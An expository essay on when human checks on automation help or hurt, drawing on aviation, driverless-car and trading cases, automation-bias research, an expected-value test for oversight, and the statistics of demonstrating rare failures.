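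Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested Bainbridge's prediction about fading skills with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but mostly sound. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

Both kinds of skill failed on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. According to the 2012 final report by France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed while the aircraft cruised at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The speed readings became unreliable, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots in control. The captain had left the cockpit to rest.

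The aircraft could still fly normally, and the crew needed only to hold a steady attitude and engine power until valid readings returned, which happened within about a minute. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall, even after the captain came back. The aircraft hit the ocean about four minutes and 20 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

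An alarm alerted the pilots of flight 447 that the automation had stopped, but they failed to understand the situation. The BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. The stall warning was also misleading. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the readings as invalid and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could then make the warning start again. A sudden handover can go well, since other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely. But the accident shows how much a successful handover depends on recent practice and clear information.

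### Supervising a car

A driver who supervises automation has much less time to catch a mistake than an airline crew in cruise. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

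The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. It did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and relied on the operator instead.

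The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and began steering a fiftieth of a second before it. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. It gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for doing too little to counter automation complacency. Five months before the crash, the company had removed the second operator from its test cars. It filmed the remaining operators but seldom reviewed the recordings.

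Ordinary drivers have the same job when they use Level 2 systems. Reagan and colleagues (2021), working with the IIHS, gave 20 drivers in Massachusetts a car with driver assistance for a month. By the end, those with a Volvo that both steered and controlled its speed were more than twice as likely to take their hands off the wheel or use a phone as at the start. Drivers whose cars controlled only speed changed less. The study was small, but the habit developed in normal traffic, with no tasks set by researchers.

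Monitoring an automated system can also be tiring. During a 40-minute simulated drive, people who monitored a partially automated car for hazards detected fewer as time passed and reported high workload and stress. A driver's attention may therefore fail even without a distraction such as a phone.

Some drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, have missed hazards they had ample time to see. In its 2024 report, NHTSA examined 109 frontal crashes involving Autopilot for which it had enough data. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, at least ten seconds before. These figures don't measure how often Autopilot drivers overlook hazards, because NHTSA did not count the times a driver intervened and no crash followed.

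### Warnings that people override

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. This created an order worth $444 billion (Financial Conduct Authority, final notice, 2024).

Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order. A pop-up also showed the trader 711 warning messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all of them without reading the rest, which the system allowed. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that began selling the shares in small pieces. The trader noticed and cancelled the order, but by then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares and some European share indices had fallen sharply. Two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, partly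 because no hard block had rejected the whole order.

A Citigroup trader mistyped one number in an order, and the bank's software produced 711 warning messages in a pop-up that made the serious ones hard to pick out. The trader could override the warnings, so stopping the order still depended on the person who had made the mistake. The case shows the weakness of warnings that a person can override. It is not evidence against trading algorithms, because the algorithm followed its instructions.

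People who see many false alarms learn to ignore alarms, including real ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. If only a quarter are true, most people respond to roughly a quarter, and some of the alarms they ignore will be real. Ignoring alarms is understandable when responding interrupts other work, but as a result, adding warnings can make each one less effective.

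### Which remedies help?

Telling people to check has had disappointing results. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Some were told to verify all the information from the automated aid, and half saw "Verify" beside each of its instructions. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Working in pairs didn't either, although the second student also had multiplication problems to solve, much as a co-pilot has other duties.

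In Skitka's study, students who had the two kinds of error explained to them followed an average of 2.59 of the 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but were no better at noticing events that the aid failed to announce. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Skitka's result supports that conclusion for missed events, but suggests that training can make people somewhat less likely to follow bad advice.

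Making people accountable has an uncertain effect on how well they catch an automated system's mistakes. Mosier and colleagues told some of their airline pilots that they would have to justify their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people, so an airline can't assume that an order would produce the same habit.

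Varying the automation's reliability improved people's detection of its failures the most, from 33% to 82% in the 1993 experiment. The person and the automation together also missed slightly fewer malfunctions, even though the automation caught fewer on its own. Automation that always caught 14 of 16 malfunctions left two for the person, who would miss about 1.3 of them at a 33% detection rate. Automation that alternated between higher and lower reliability left an average of 4.5, of which a person catching 82% would miss about 0.8.

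Making good automation less reliable to keep people alert would let more faults through. A system that catches 999 faults in 1,000 misses one, even if nobody is watching. If engineers made it as unreliable as the alternating system, about 50 in 1,000 would get past both the machine and an alert person. Bainbridge also warned that operators would stop trusting a computer designed to fail on purpose. Giving the task back to the person from time to time is safer. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that ten minutes of manual monitoring improved people's detection of failures after the automation resumed.

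Planting faults keeps people used to finding them without making the real system less reliable. Airport scanners, for example, can add images of weapons to scans of real luggage. A laboratory study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) supports the idea. People who searched images for a target such as a tool missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Planting a fault in an aircraft or a car on the road would be dangerous, so pilots and drivers would have to encounter most planted faults in a simulator.

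Bahner and colleagues let some participants experience wrong diagnoses from an automated aid during training, while others only heard that the aid could be wrong. Those who experienced the errors later checked more of the relevant readings. They still didn't check everything, and they were not clearly less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, so more checking doesn't guarantee that people will catch more mistakes.

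Attention monitoring uses a camera or a steering wheel sensor to detect and warn an inattentive driver. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggering 3,858 warnings. They usually responded within a few seconds, and fewer warnings escalated as the weeks passed. The drivers had learned to respond in time, but that doesn't mean they were paying attention, since a driver can nudge the wheel and go back to eating lunch.

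A driver-monitoring camera, however accurate, can't tell whether drivers understand what they see. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour, after warning them that it had limits. The automated car then failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Twenty-one people (28%) crashed into the object even though they were looking at it, and some of them had their hands on the wheel. Many said afterwards that they had expected the car to stop or steer around it.

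A reviewer with more time can make a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, which makes the check more independent. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's recommendation. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations from the AI did, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective methods least, which could be a problem for a bank that wants staff to use them every day.

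People who judge a case before seeing the system's answer can also be too reluctant to change their minds. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded their own finding first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. A risk manager could record a judgement first on a large trade that can wait ten minutes, but a driver has no time to form one before the car turns.

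## When does a human check improve the result, and when does it make it worse?

A human check improves the result when it prevents more harm than it causes. A person who can overrule a machine will catch some of its mistakes but will also overturn some of its correct decisions, and every check takes time. Someone who catches half of a machine's errors may still do more harm than good if those errors are very rare.

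### An expected-value test

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, set out a way to decide whether a person or a machine should have the job of detecting a failure. They used expected value, in which each possible gain or loss counts in proportion to its probability. The calculation needs the rates at which the person and the machine miss failures and raise false alarms, how common failures are, and what each kind of mistake costs. Similar reasoning gives a test for adding a human check to an automated system. The check pays when

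p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × M + c

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of the machine's decisions that are wrong | 1 in 10,000 |
| d | Share of those wrong decisions that the person catches | 1 in 2 |
| f | Share of the machine's correct decisions that the person wrongly overturns | 1 in 1,000 |
| L | Loss from a wrong decision that nobody catches | L |
| M | Loss from overturning a correct decision | L, then L/100 |
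| c | Cost of checking one decision, including the delay | Unknown |

The left side is the average loss the check prevents per decision, and the right side is the average loss it causes plus the cost of checking.

In this example, the machine makes 100 mistakes in a million decisions. The person catches 50 of them but also overturns about 1,000 of the 999,900 correct decisions. If a wrong override is as damaging as a missed error, the check does about twenty times as much harm as good, even before counting the expense of checking. Collision-avoidance commands in aircraft come close to meeting that condition, because a pilot who rejects a correct command may fly into the other aircraft.

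The result is different if overruling the machine leads to a safe fallback. A pilot who breaks off a good automatic landing usually wastes only some fuel and time. Suppose a wrong override does a hundredth as much damage as a missed error, so that M is L/100. Over a million decisions, the check now prevents 50L in losses and causes about 10L. The check is worthwhile if c is below about 0.00004L. If a missed error costs $1 million, a firm could spend up to about $40 on checking each decision. That might pay for a quick look at a large trade, but not at each of the thousands of quotes a market-making algorithm sends in a second.

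A check that once helped can become harmful as the machine improves. Suppose engineers reduce the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, while the person overrules correct decisions as often as before. Over a million decisions, the check prevents an average loss of only 0.5L and still causes losses of 10L, so it is no longer worthwhile even with the safe fallback. An institution would need strong evidence of such a low error rate before removing the check, and that evidence is hard to collect.

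Minimising the average loss can also be the wrong goal. If one bad order could bankrupt a trading firm, the firm may reasonably pay for a check that loses a little money on average, much as people buy insurance. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discussed criteria other than expected value.

### Measuring what the person catches

The detection rate d must be measured on cases the machine gets wrong. Pilots who catch 90 of 100 faults planted at random in a simulator may catch far fewer real ones if their display shares the autopilot's faulty height reading. Using the simulator's figure in the test would then greatly overstate the check's usefulness.

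*Systems with Human Monitors* analysed a person and an automated alarm as two detectors with partly related errors. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to best balance detections against false alarms for the alarm alone. The paper showed that this threshold is not the best one for the alarm and the person together, because the person monitors differently in response to the alarms.

To measure d directly, a firm could mix decisions that later proved wrong with correct ones and give them to reviewers who don't know which are which. Estimating d to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 machine errors, and a machine that errs once in 10,000 decisions would make about 100 errors in a million decisions. The firm can also estimate f from the correct decisions, but reviewers who know the test contains many errors may overrule the machine more readily than they would at work.

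### Should the better judge decide alone?

Psychologists were comparing experts with simple formulas long before modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that predicted outcomes such as success in training or whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even formulas that gave every factor the same weight often predicted better than experts. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a tired or distracted expert may not.

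An expert who sees a formula's answer can still do worse than the formula alone. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) described a study by Leli and Filskov of brain damage, in which a formula classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians classified 58% correctly on their own and 75% after seeing the formula's result, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that when an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, the person can do better by always following it. It is then unclear why the person should take part, unless there are ethical or legal reasons.

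The usual argument for a human check is that a person may know a decisive fact that the system lacks. In the best-known example, from Meehl himself, a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. In trading, a share price may halve overnight because the company has split each share into two. A program with no record of the split may treat the shares as a bargain, and a trader who read the announcement can stop the order.

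Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted that experts are sometimes right to overrule a formula, but found that they do so too often. When experts were free to depart from the formula, they made more wrong corrections than right ones. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found a similar problem in 15 companies that used a test to rank job applicants. Managers who more often hired against the test's ranking hired workers who left sooner. If the managers had mostly been acting on useful information the test missed, their workers should have stayed longer.

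The better judge should therefore decide alone if nobody can tell which cases it gets wrong. A firm that thinks its staff can tell when the machine is wrong might let them overrule it only when they can name a fact it did not receive, such as the share split. The firm might then count how often they were right. This rule would probably prevent many mistaken overrides, but nobody can list every decisive fact in advance, and a pilot may notice that something is wrong before being able to say what it is.

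### Experiments that combine people with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

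The average combines gains and losses. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people the same kind of help from an equally accurate AI on different tasks.

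| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors (63%) in every 100 images. In the hotel task, they introduced at least four more errors than they fixed in every 100 reviews. If people's errors and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of the two would have been right on about 88% of the hotel reviews, which would have left plenty of room for improvement. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

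These results don't justify Wilson and colleagues' inference that better AI models may lead to worse outcomes, because the loss is relative to the AI working alone. When the AI was the better judge, people and AI together still beat people alone by 0.74 standard deviations. A better model could improve the combined result and still do better alone.

The meta-analysis covers very different conditions from those in a cockpit or on a trading floor. The AI in Cabrera's experiments was wrong 27% of the time, a failure rate far too high for an automatic landing. Many participants were students or online workers rather than trained operators. Most of the experiments measured accuracy or quality, whereas the expected-value test gives a crash far more weight than a needless go-around. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned some parts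 of the work to the AI and others to people in advance. Those combinations did 0.22 standard deviations better than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Later work suggests that the experiments may have underestimated people. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants judged 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learned whether their answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions that gave participants the correct answer after each case. Combined human–AI results were about 0.34 standard deviations better in these conditions, though the uncertainty interval just included zero.

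Feedback mattered most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, but that estimate comes from only 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero. Explanations may be useful only once people can see when one goes with a wrong answer. But none of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

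Reviewers will get the least feedback when they check the most reliable automation. A reviewer who checks 100 decisions a day from a machine that errs once in 10,000 will see about one error every 100 working days. Berger and colleagues warn that people also learn poorly from late or unclear feedback. A trader can find out within minutes that stopping an order was a mistake, but a pilot who breaks off an automatic landing may never learn whether it would have gone well.

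### Acting without consent during take-off

Waiting for a pilot to approve an automated decision takes time that an aircraft on the runway may not have. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilots must either stop or take off and return to land. The choice depends on V1, a speed calculated for each take-off from the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. The pilots should stop if the aircraft is below V1, but continue once it has reached V1, because there may not be enough runway left to stop. They have only a second or two to notice the alert, understand it, decide and pull back the throttles, and at 150 knots the aircraft covers about 150 metres in two seconds.

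A wrong decision to stop can be disastrous. AIN (2015) gives figures from an American training guide covering about 430 million take-offs from 1958 to 2003. Pilots aborted 143,000 of them, and 97 of those ended in a fatal accident or serious damage to the aircraft. Only 21% of the 97 involved an engine failure. In more than half of such accidents, the pilots began to stop after V1. These figures can't show how often pilots abort wrongly, because nobody knows how many of the other aborted take-offs would have ended in a crash if the crew had continued.

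*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) uses a mathematical model to compare the expected losses when the pilot or the computer decides whether to abort a takeoff after an engine-failure alert. In the model, the alert may be false, the pilot may misunderstand the situation or be unable to decide, and the losses from a wrong or late decision vary with its timing. Inagaki found that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, the highest speed at which the crew can still safely begin to abort. When the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate, the computer should decide without waiting for consent. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the situation.

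The expected-value test helps explain the result. At low speed, stopping is safe, so a pilot who stops for a false alert causes little more than a delay. Near V1, the same mistake can send the aircraft off the end of the runway. Waiting also becomes dangerous, because a correct decision to stop may come too late to work. M and c both rise within seconds, although the pilot, the computer and the alert are the same.

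Inagaki proved this result for the model, so it depends on the model's assumptions about pilots and sensors. Inagaki concluded in the original paper that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot, though airlines still leave it to the pilots.

Better displays can help, but perhaps not enough. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, and pilots can make mistakes translating it into an action. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found in an experiment that a plain "Go" or "Abort" message worked better, but people who saw it were still less accurate than a system that transferred the decision between person and computer. Designers of some aircraft already withhold information to prevent mistakes, keeping the fire bell silent after V1 until the aircraft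 has climbed to about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed, so that it doesn't startle the pilots into stopping.

Inagaki also describes a case in which a computer could have acted without the pilots' consent at almost no risk. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, in Colombia, when a warning told the pilots that they were about to hit the ground. They applied full power and pulled up, but forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that they had extended earlier to descend. The aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. Pilots have no reason to use full power and speed brakes together, so a computer that retracted the brakes would hardly ever overrule a sensible choice.

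Letting a person veto an automated action is a compromise between requiring their approval and letting the system act alone. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) simulated operators and automation dealing with a burst pipe in a nuclear power plant. On average, the work finished soonest when the computer announced each action and went ahead unless the operator objected within a set time, but the operators had the least mental work when the computer acted first and told them afterwards.

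### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Waymo's remote assistants advise a car but do not take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Two cases from 2025 and 2026 show how this help can make things worse, through delay in San Francisco and a wrong answer in Austin.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and the power cut caused a backlog of these requests. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo reported that a car waits until an assistant answers its request,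 and that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some stopped cars blocked buses and fire engines. A Waymo representative told the regulator that cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). San Francisco told the regulator of three events that directly affected the fire department's response, and said that its records could not give a complete picture. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach Waymo, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA).

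A human check that is usually quick can become slow when requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 35 requests arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting and the next one must wait five minutes. A company that measured the average delay on ordinary days would badly underestimate c for a power cut.

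Stopping was also a poor fallback in San Francisco, because the stopped cars blocked the road and, in some cases, one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that an assistant may need to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Waymo has not published how many confirmation requests prevented a dangerous crossing, so outsiders can't tell whether the check was worthwhile even in normal conditions. The company said afterwards that it would update its software to cross junctions more decisively when a power cut has put out the traffic lights.

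In the Austin school-bus case of 12 January, the taxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights flashing and stop arms out. It drove on only after a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, told it that the signals were not active. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), confirms that the assistant's answer was wrong.

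The taxi had already made the correct decision when it asked for help, and the agent overturned it. In the test's terms, the possible loss was a child's life. The preliminary report doesn't say what the agent could see or why the answer was wrong, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

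One wrong answer can't show how often assistants make this mistake. Investigators would need to know how many times cars stopped correctly for a bus and asked for help, how many of the answers were wrong, and how many buses cars passed without asking. If a car asks about 30% of the situations it would otherwise get wrong, and assistants answer 90% of those requests correctly, the check catches 27% of the errors. More accurate assistants could raise that figure to 30% at most.

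A company could reduce the harm from an assistant's wrong answers by limiting what the assistant can do. For example, an assistant might be able to tell a moving car to stop for a school bus, but not tell a stopped car to pass one while the car's cameras still show extended stop arms. Under that rule, the taxi in Austin would have remained stopped if its software had recognised the arms. However, a car would wait longer, and perhaps block a lane, whenever its software mistook another object for a stop arm.

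## How much evidence would show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough?

Testing alone cannot show that a system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, because the test would take centuries. The standard for driverless cars is easier to test, since American road traffic kills about one person every 90 million miles, but Waymo has not yet driven far enough to show that its cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. Anyone who removes a human check because the machine's errors are very rare therefore needs more evidence than a record without catastrophic failures.

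### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes N trials, such as landings or miles, without a failure. Assume that every trial has the same probability p of failing and that no trial affects another. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − p)^N. A high p makes a clean record unlikely, so statisticians look for the value of p at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

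Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

When a system has had no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper bound on its failure rate. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 landings without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the landings alone can't rule out a rate that high.

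In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

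Each death along the way raises the distance required.

| Deaths observed | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/N | 711 million |

Showing that driverless cars are somewhat safer than human drivers takes much longer, because a small difference is hard to tell from luck. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars with a death rate 20% below the human one would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

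### Failures too rare to test for

The usual target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 test aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to complete those hours, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

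Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, examined ways to avoid such long tests in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find bugs, but the extrapolation would have to reach far beyond what they had observed. Another is to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure rates, which is valid only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could confirm that independence without tests about as long as the ones this method was supposed to replace.

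Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, treating all rates as equally likely, and then watches it run for t hours without a failure. For that person, the probability that the program will survive another s hours is t/(t + s), so it has only an even chance of running another t hours without a failure. To have a 99% chance of surviving the next 10,000 hours, it would need to have already run for 990,000 hours without a failure.

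Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a program might be this reliable, and that decades of service in a large fleet might eventually provide good evidence of it. They objected to claiming to know it before the program enters service. Aviation authorities largely avoid the problem by judging how engineers designed and checked the software, without asking for a measured failure rate.

### Waymo's fatal crashes

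Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 almost equal the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo drove most of those miles while carrying paying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible for a test fleet to cover that distance before the cars entered public use.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024. That was weak evidence of safety, because average human drivers would have had nearly an even chance of avoiding a fatal crash over the 50 million miles Waymo drove in that period. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, described it as the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

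In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian, according to the company. Another driver then struck the motorcyclist and fled (Boing Boing, *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona*, 2025). On 7 August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, police said (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Metzger counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo by 28 August, none considered the company's fault (*Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, 2026).

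Only the first two crashes belong in the comparison, since the Dallas crash happened after June and outside the five cities in Waymo's mileage. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would result in about three deaths. But the Waymo figure is a count of cars in fatal crashes, so the human figure should be too. An average fatal crash kills slightly more than one person and involves about one and a half vehicles, so three deaths correspond to about four vehicles.

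Four is a rough estimate. The national rate includes rural roads, which are deadlier per mile than Waymo's streets, and freeways, which are safer. It has also changed, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then rising to about 1.4 in 2021. Waymo's benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or death implies that 58 human-driven vehicles would have been in such crashes over the same distance. If one in ten of those were in a fatal crash, the expected number would be about six. The result depends heavily on which estimate is right.

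| Vehicles in fatal crashes expected of human drivers | Chance that human drivers would have two or fewer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 8 | 1% |

If four is the right number of crashes to expect from human drivers, Waymo's two are half that, but human drivers would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 2.3 cars in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and the human rate is about 1.5. Waymo's cars may therefore be in fatal crashes more often than human-driven ones, though a rate several times higher is very unlikely. If Waymo's true rate were half the human one, the company would need to drive about 1.3 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that its rate is lower.

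Some would leave out both crashes because Waymo didn't cause them. By the rule of three, its cars would then cause at most 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers cause about one over the same distance, since most fatal crashes have at least one driver to blame. Leaving out the two crashes therefore shows only that Waymo is probably not much worse than human drivers. Police also assign blame under traffic law, and a better driver might have prevented a death even when the actual driver wasn't to blame.

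### Could less serious crashes stand in for deaths?

Counting all crashes gives an answer much sooner. In a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) pointed out that about a million crash-free miles would be enough to show that driverless cars crash no more often than people. Seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. Thomas (2016) replied that this works only if the cars face the same range of conditions as human drivers, and face each condition as often.

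Bishop's argument also depends on the share of crashes that are fatal being about the same for human drivers and machines. Of Waymo's roughly three crashes with a serious injury or death, two were probably the fatal ones in Tempe and San Francisco. Among human drivers, crashes with serious injuries outnumber fatal ones several times over. Three crashes are far too few to show that Waymo's ratio is different, but they give some reason to doubt that its 95% reduction in serious crashes means a 95% reduction in deaths.

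A car could also avoid ordinary collisions very well and still have a rare fault that kills people. It might brake perfectly for every car ahead but fail to recognise an overturned lorry across a dark road. Its low crash rate would be little evidence of whether it had that fault until it encountered such a lorry.

### When past evidence stops applying

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. A Waymo crash report filed in March 2026 lists the car's software as "5th Generation ADS, Version 10", and one filed in July lists "Version 11", according to copies in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) and a later report on the same site. The labels don't show how much changed. Waymo's four largest markets added about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 15 million a month. If the count of miles had to restart with each version,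 the fleet would need about 18 months at that rate to cover 275 million miles, and a new version could arrive long before then.

Miles driven before a software update should count only in part as evidence about the new version. Most updates leave most of the system unchanged and many fix known faults, but an update can also make something worse. A company can justify counting some of the earlier miles by replaying old situations with the new software and checking that it handles them at least as well. How much those miles count then depends on how good the replay is, which engineers have to judge because it can't be determined from the mileage.

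Moving to a new city raises a similar problem. Waymo says the cities in its published comparison have no appreciable snowfall, yet its cars now drive in Denver. Another 100 million miles in Phoenix would reduce the uncertainty in Waymo's average but provide almost no evidence about braking on ice. Each unfamiliar condition needs its own evidence, which takes longer to collect when the condition is rare.

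Cars that share software are also not independent trials. The school-bus violations, which The Robot Report describes in Atlanta as well as Austin, came from a shared fault. A worse one might affect thousands of cars on the same day, for example after a faulty map update. If such a fault had a 1% chance of occurring each year and would kill 1,000 people, it would cause ten deaths a year on average, but none in 99 years out of 100.

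For that kind of failure, the number of trials is closer to the number of software releases than to the number of miles driven. After ten releases without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one causes a disaster is about 26%. The real chance is presumably much lower, but the reasons to think so come from how the company tests and introduces its releases.

### Trading losses on a few extreme days

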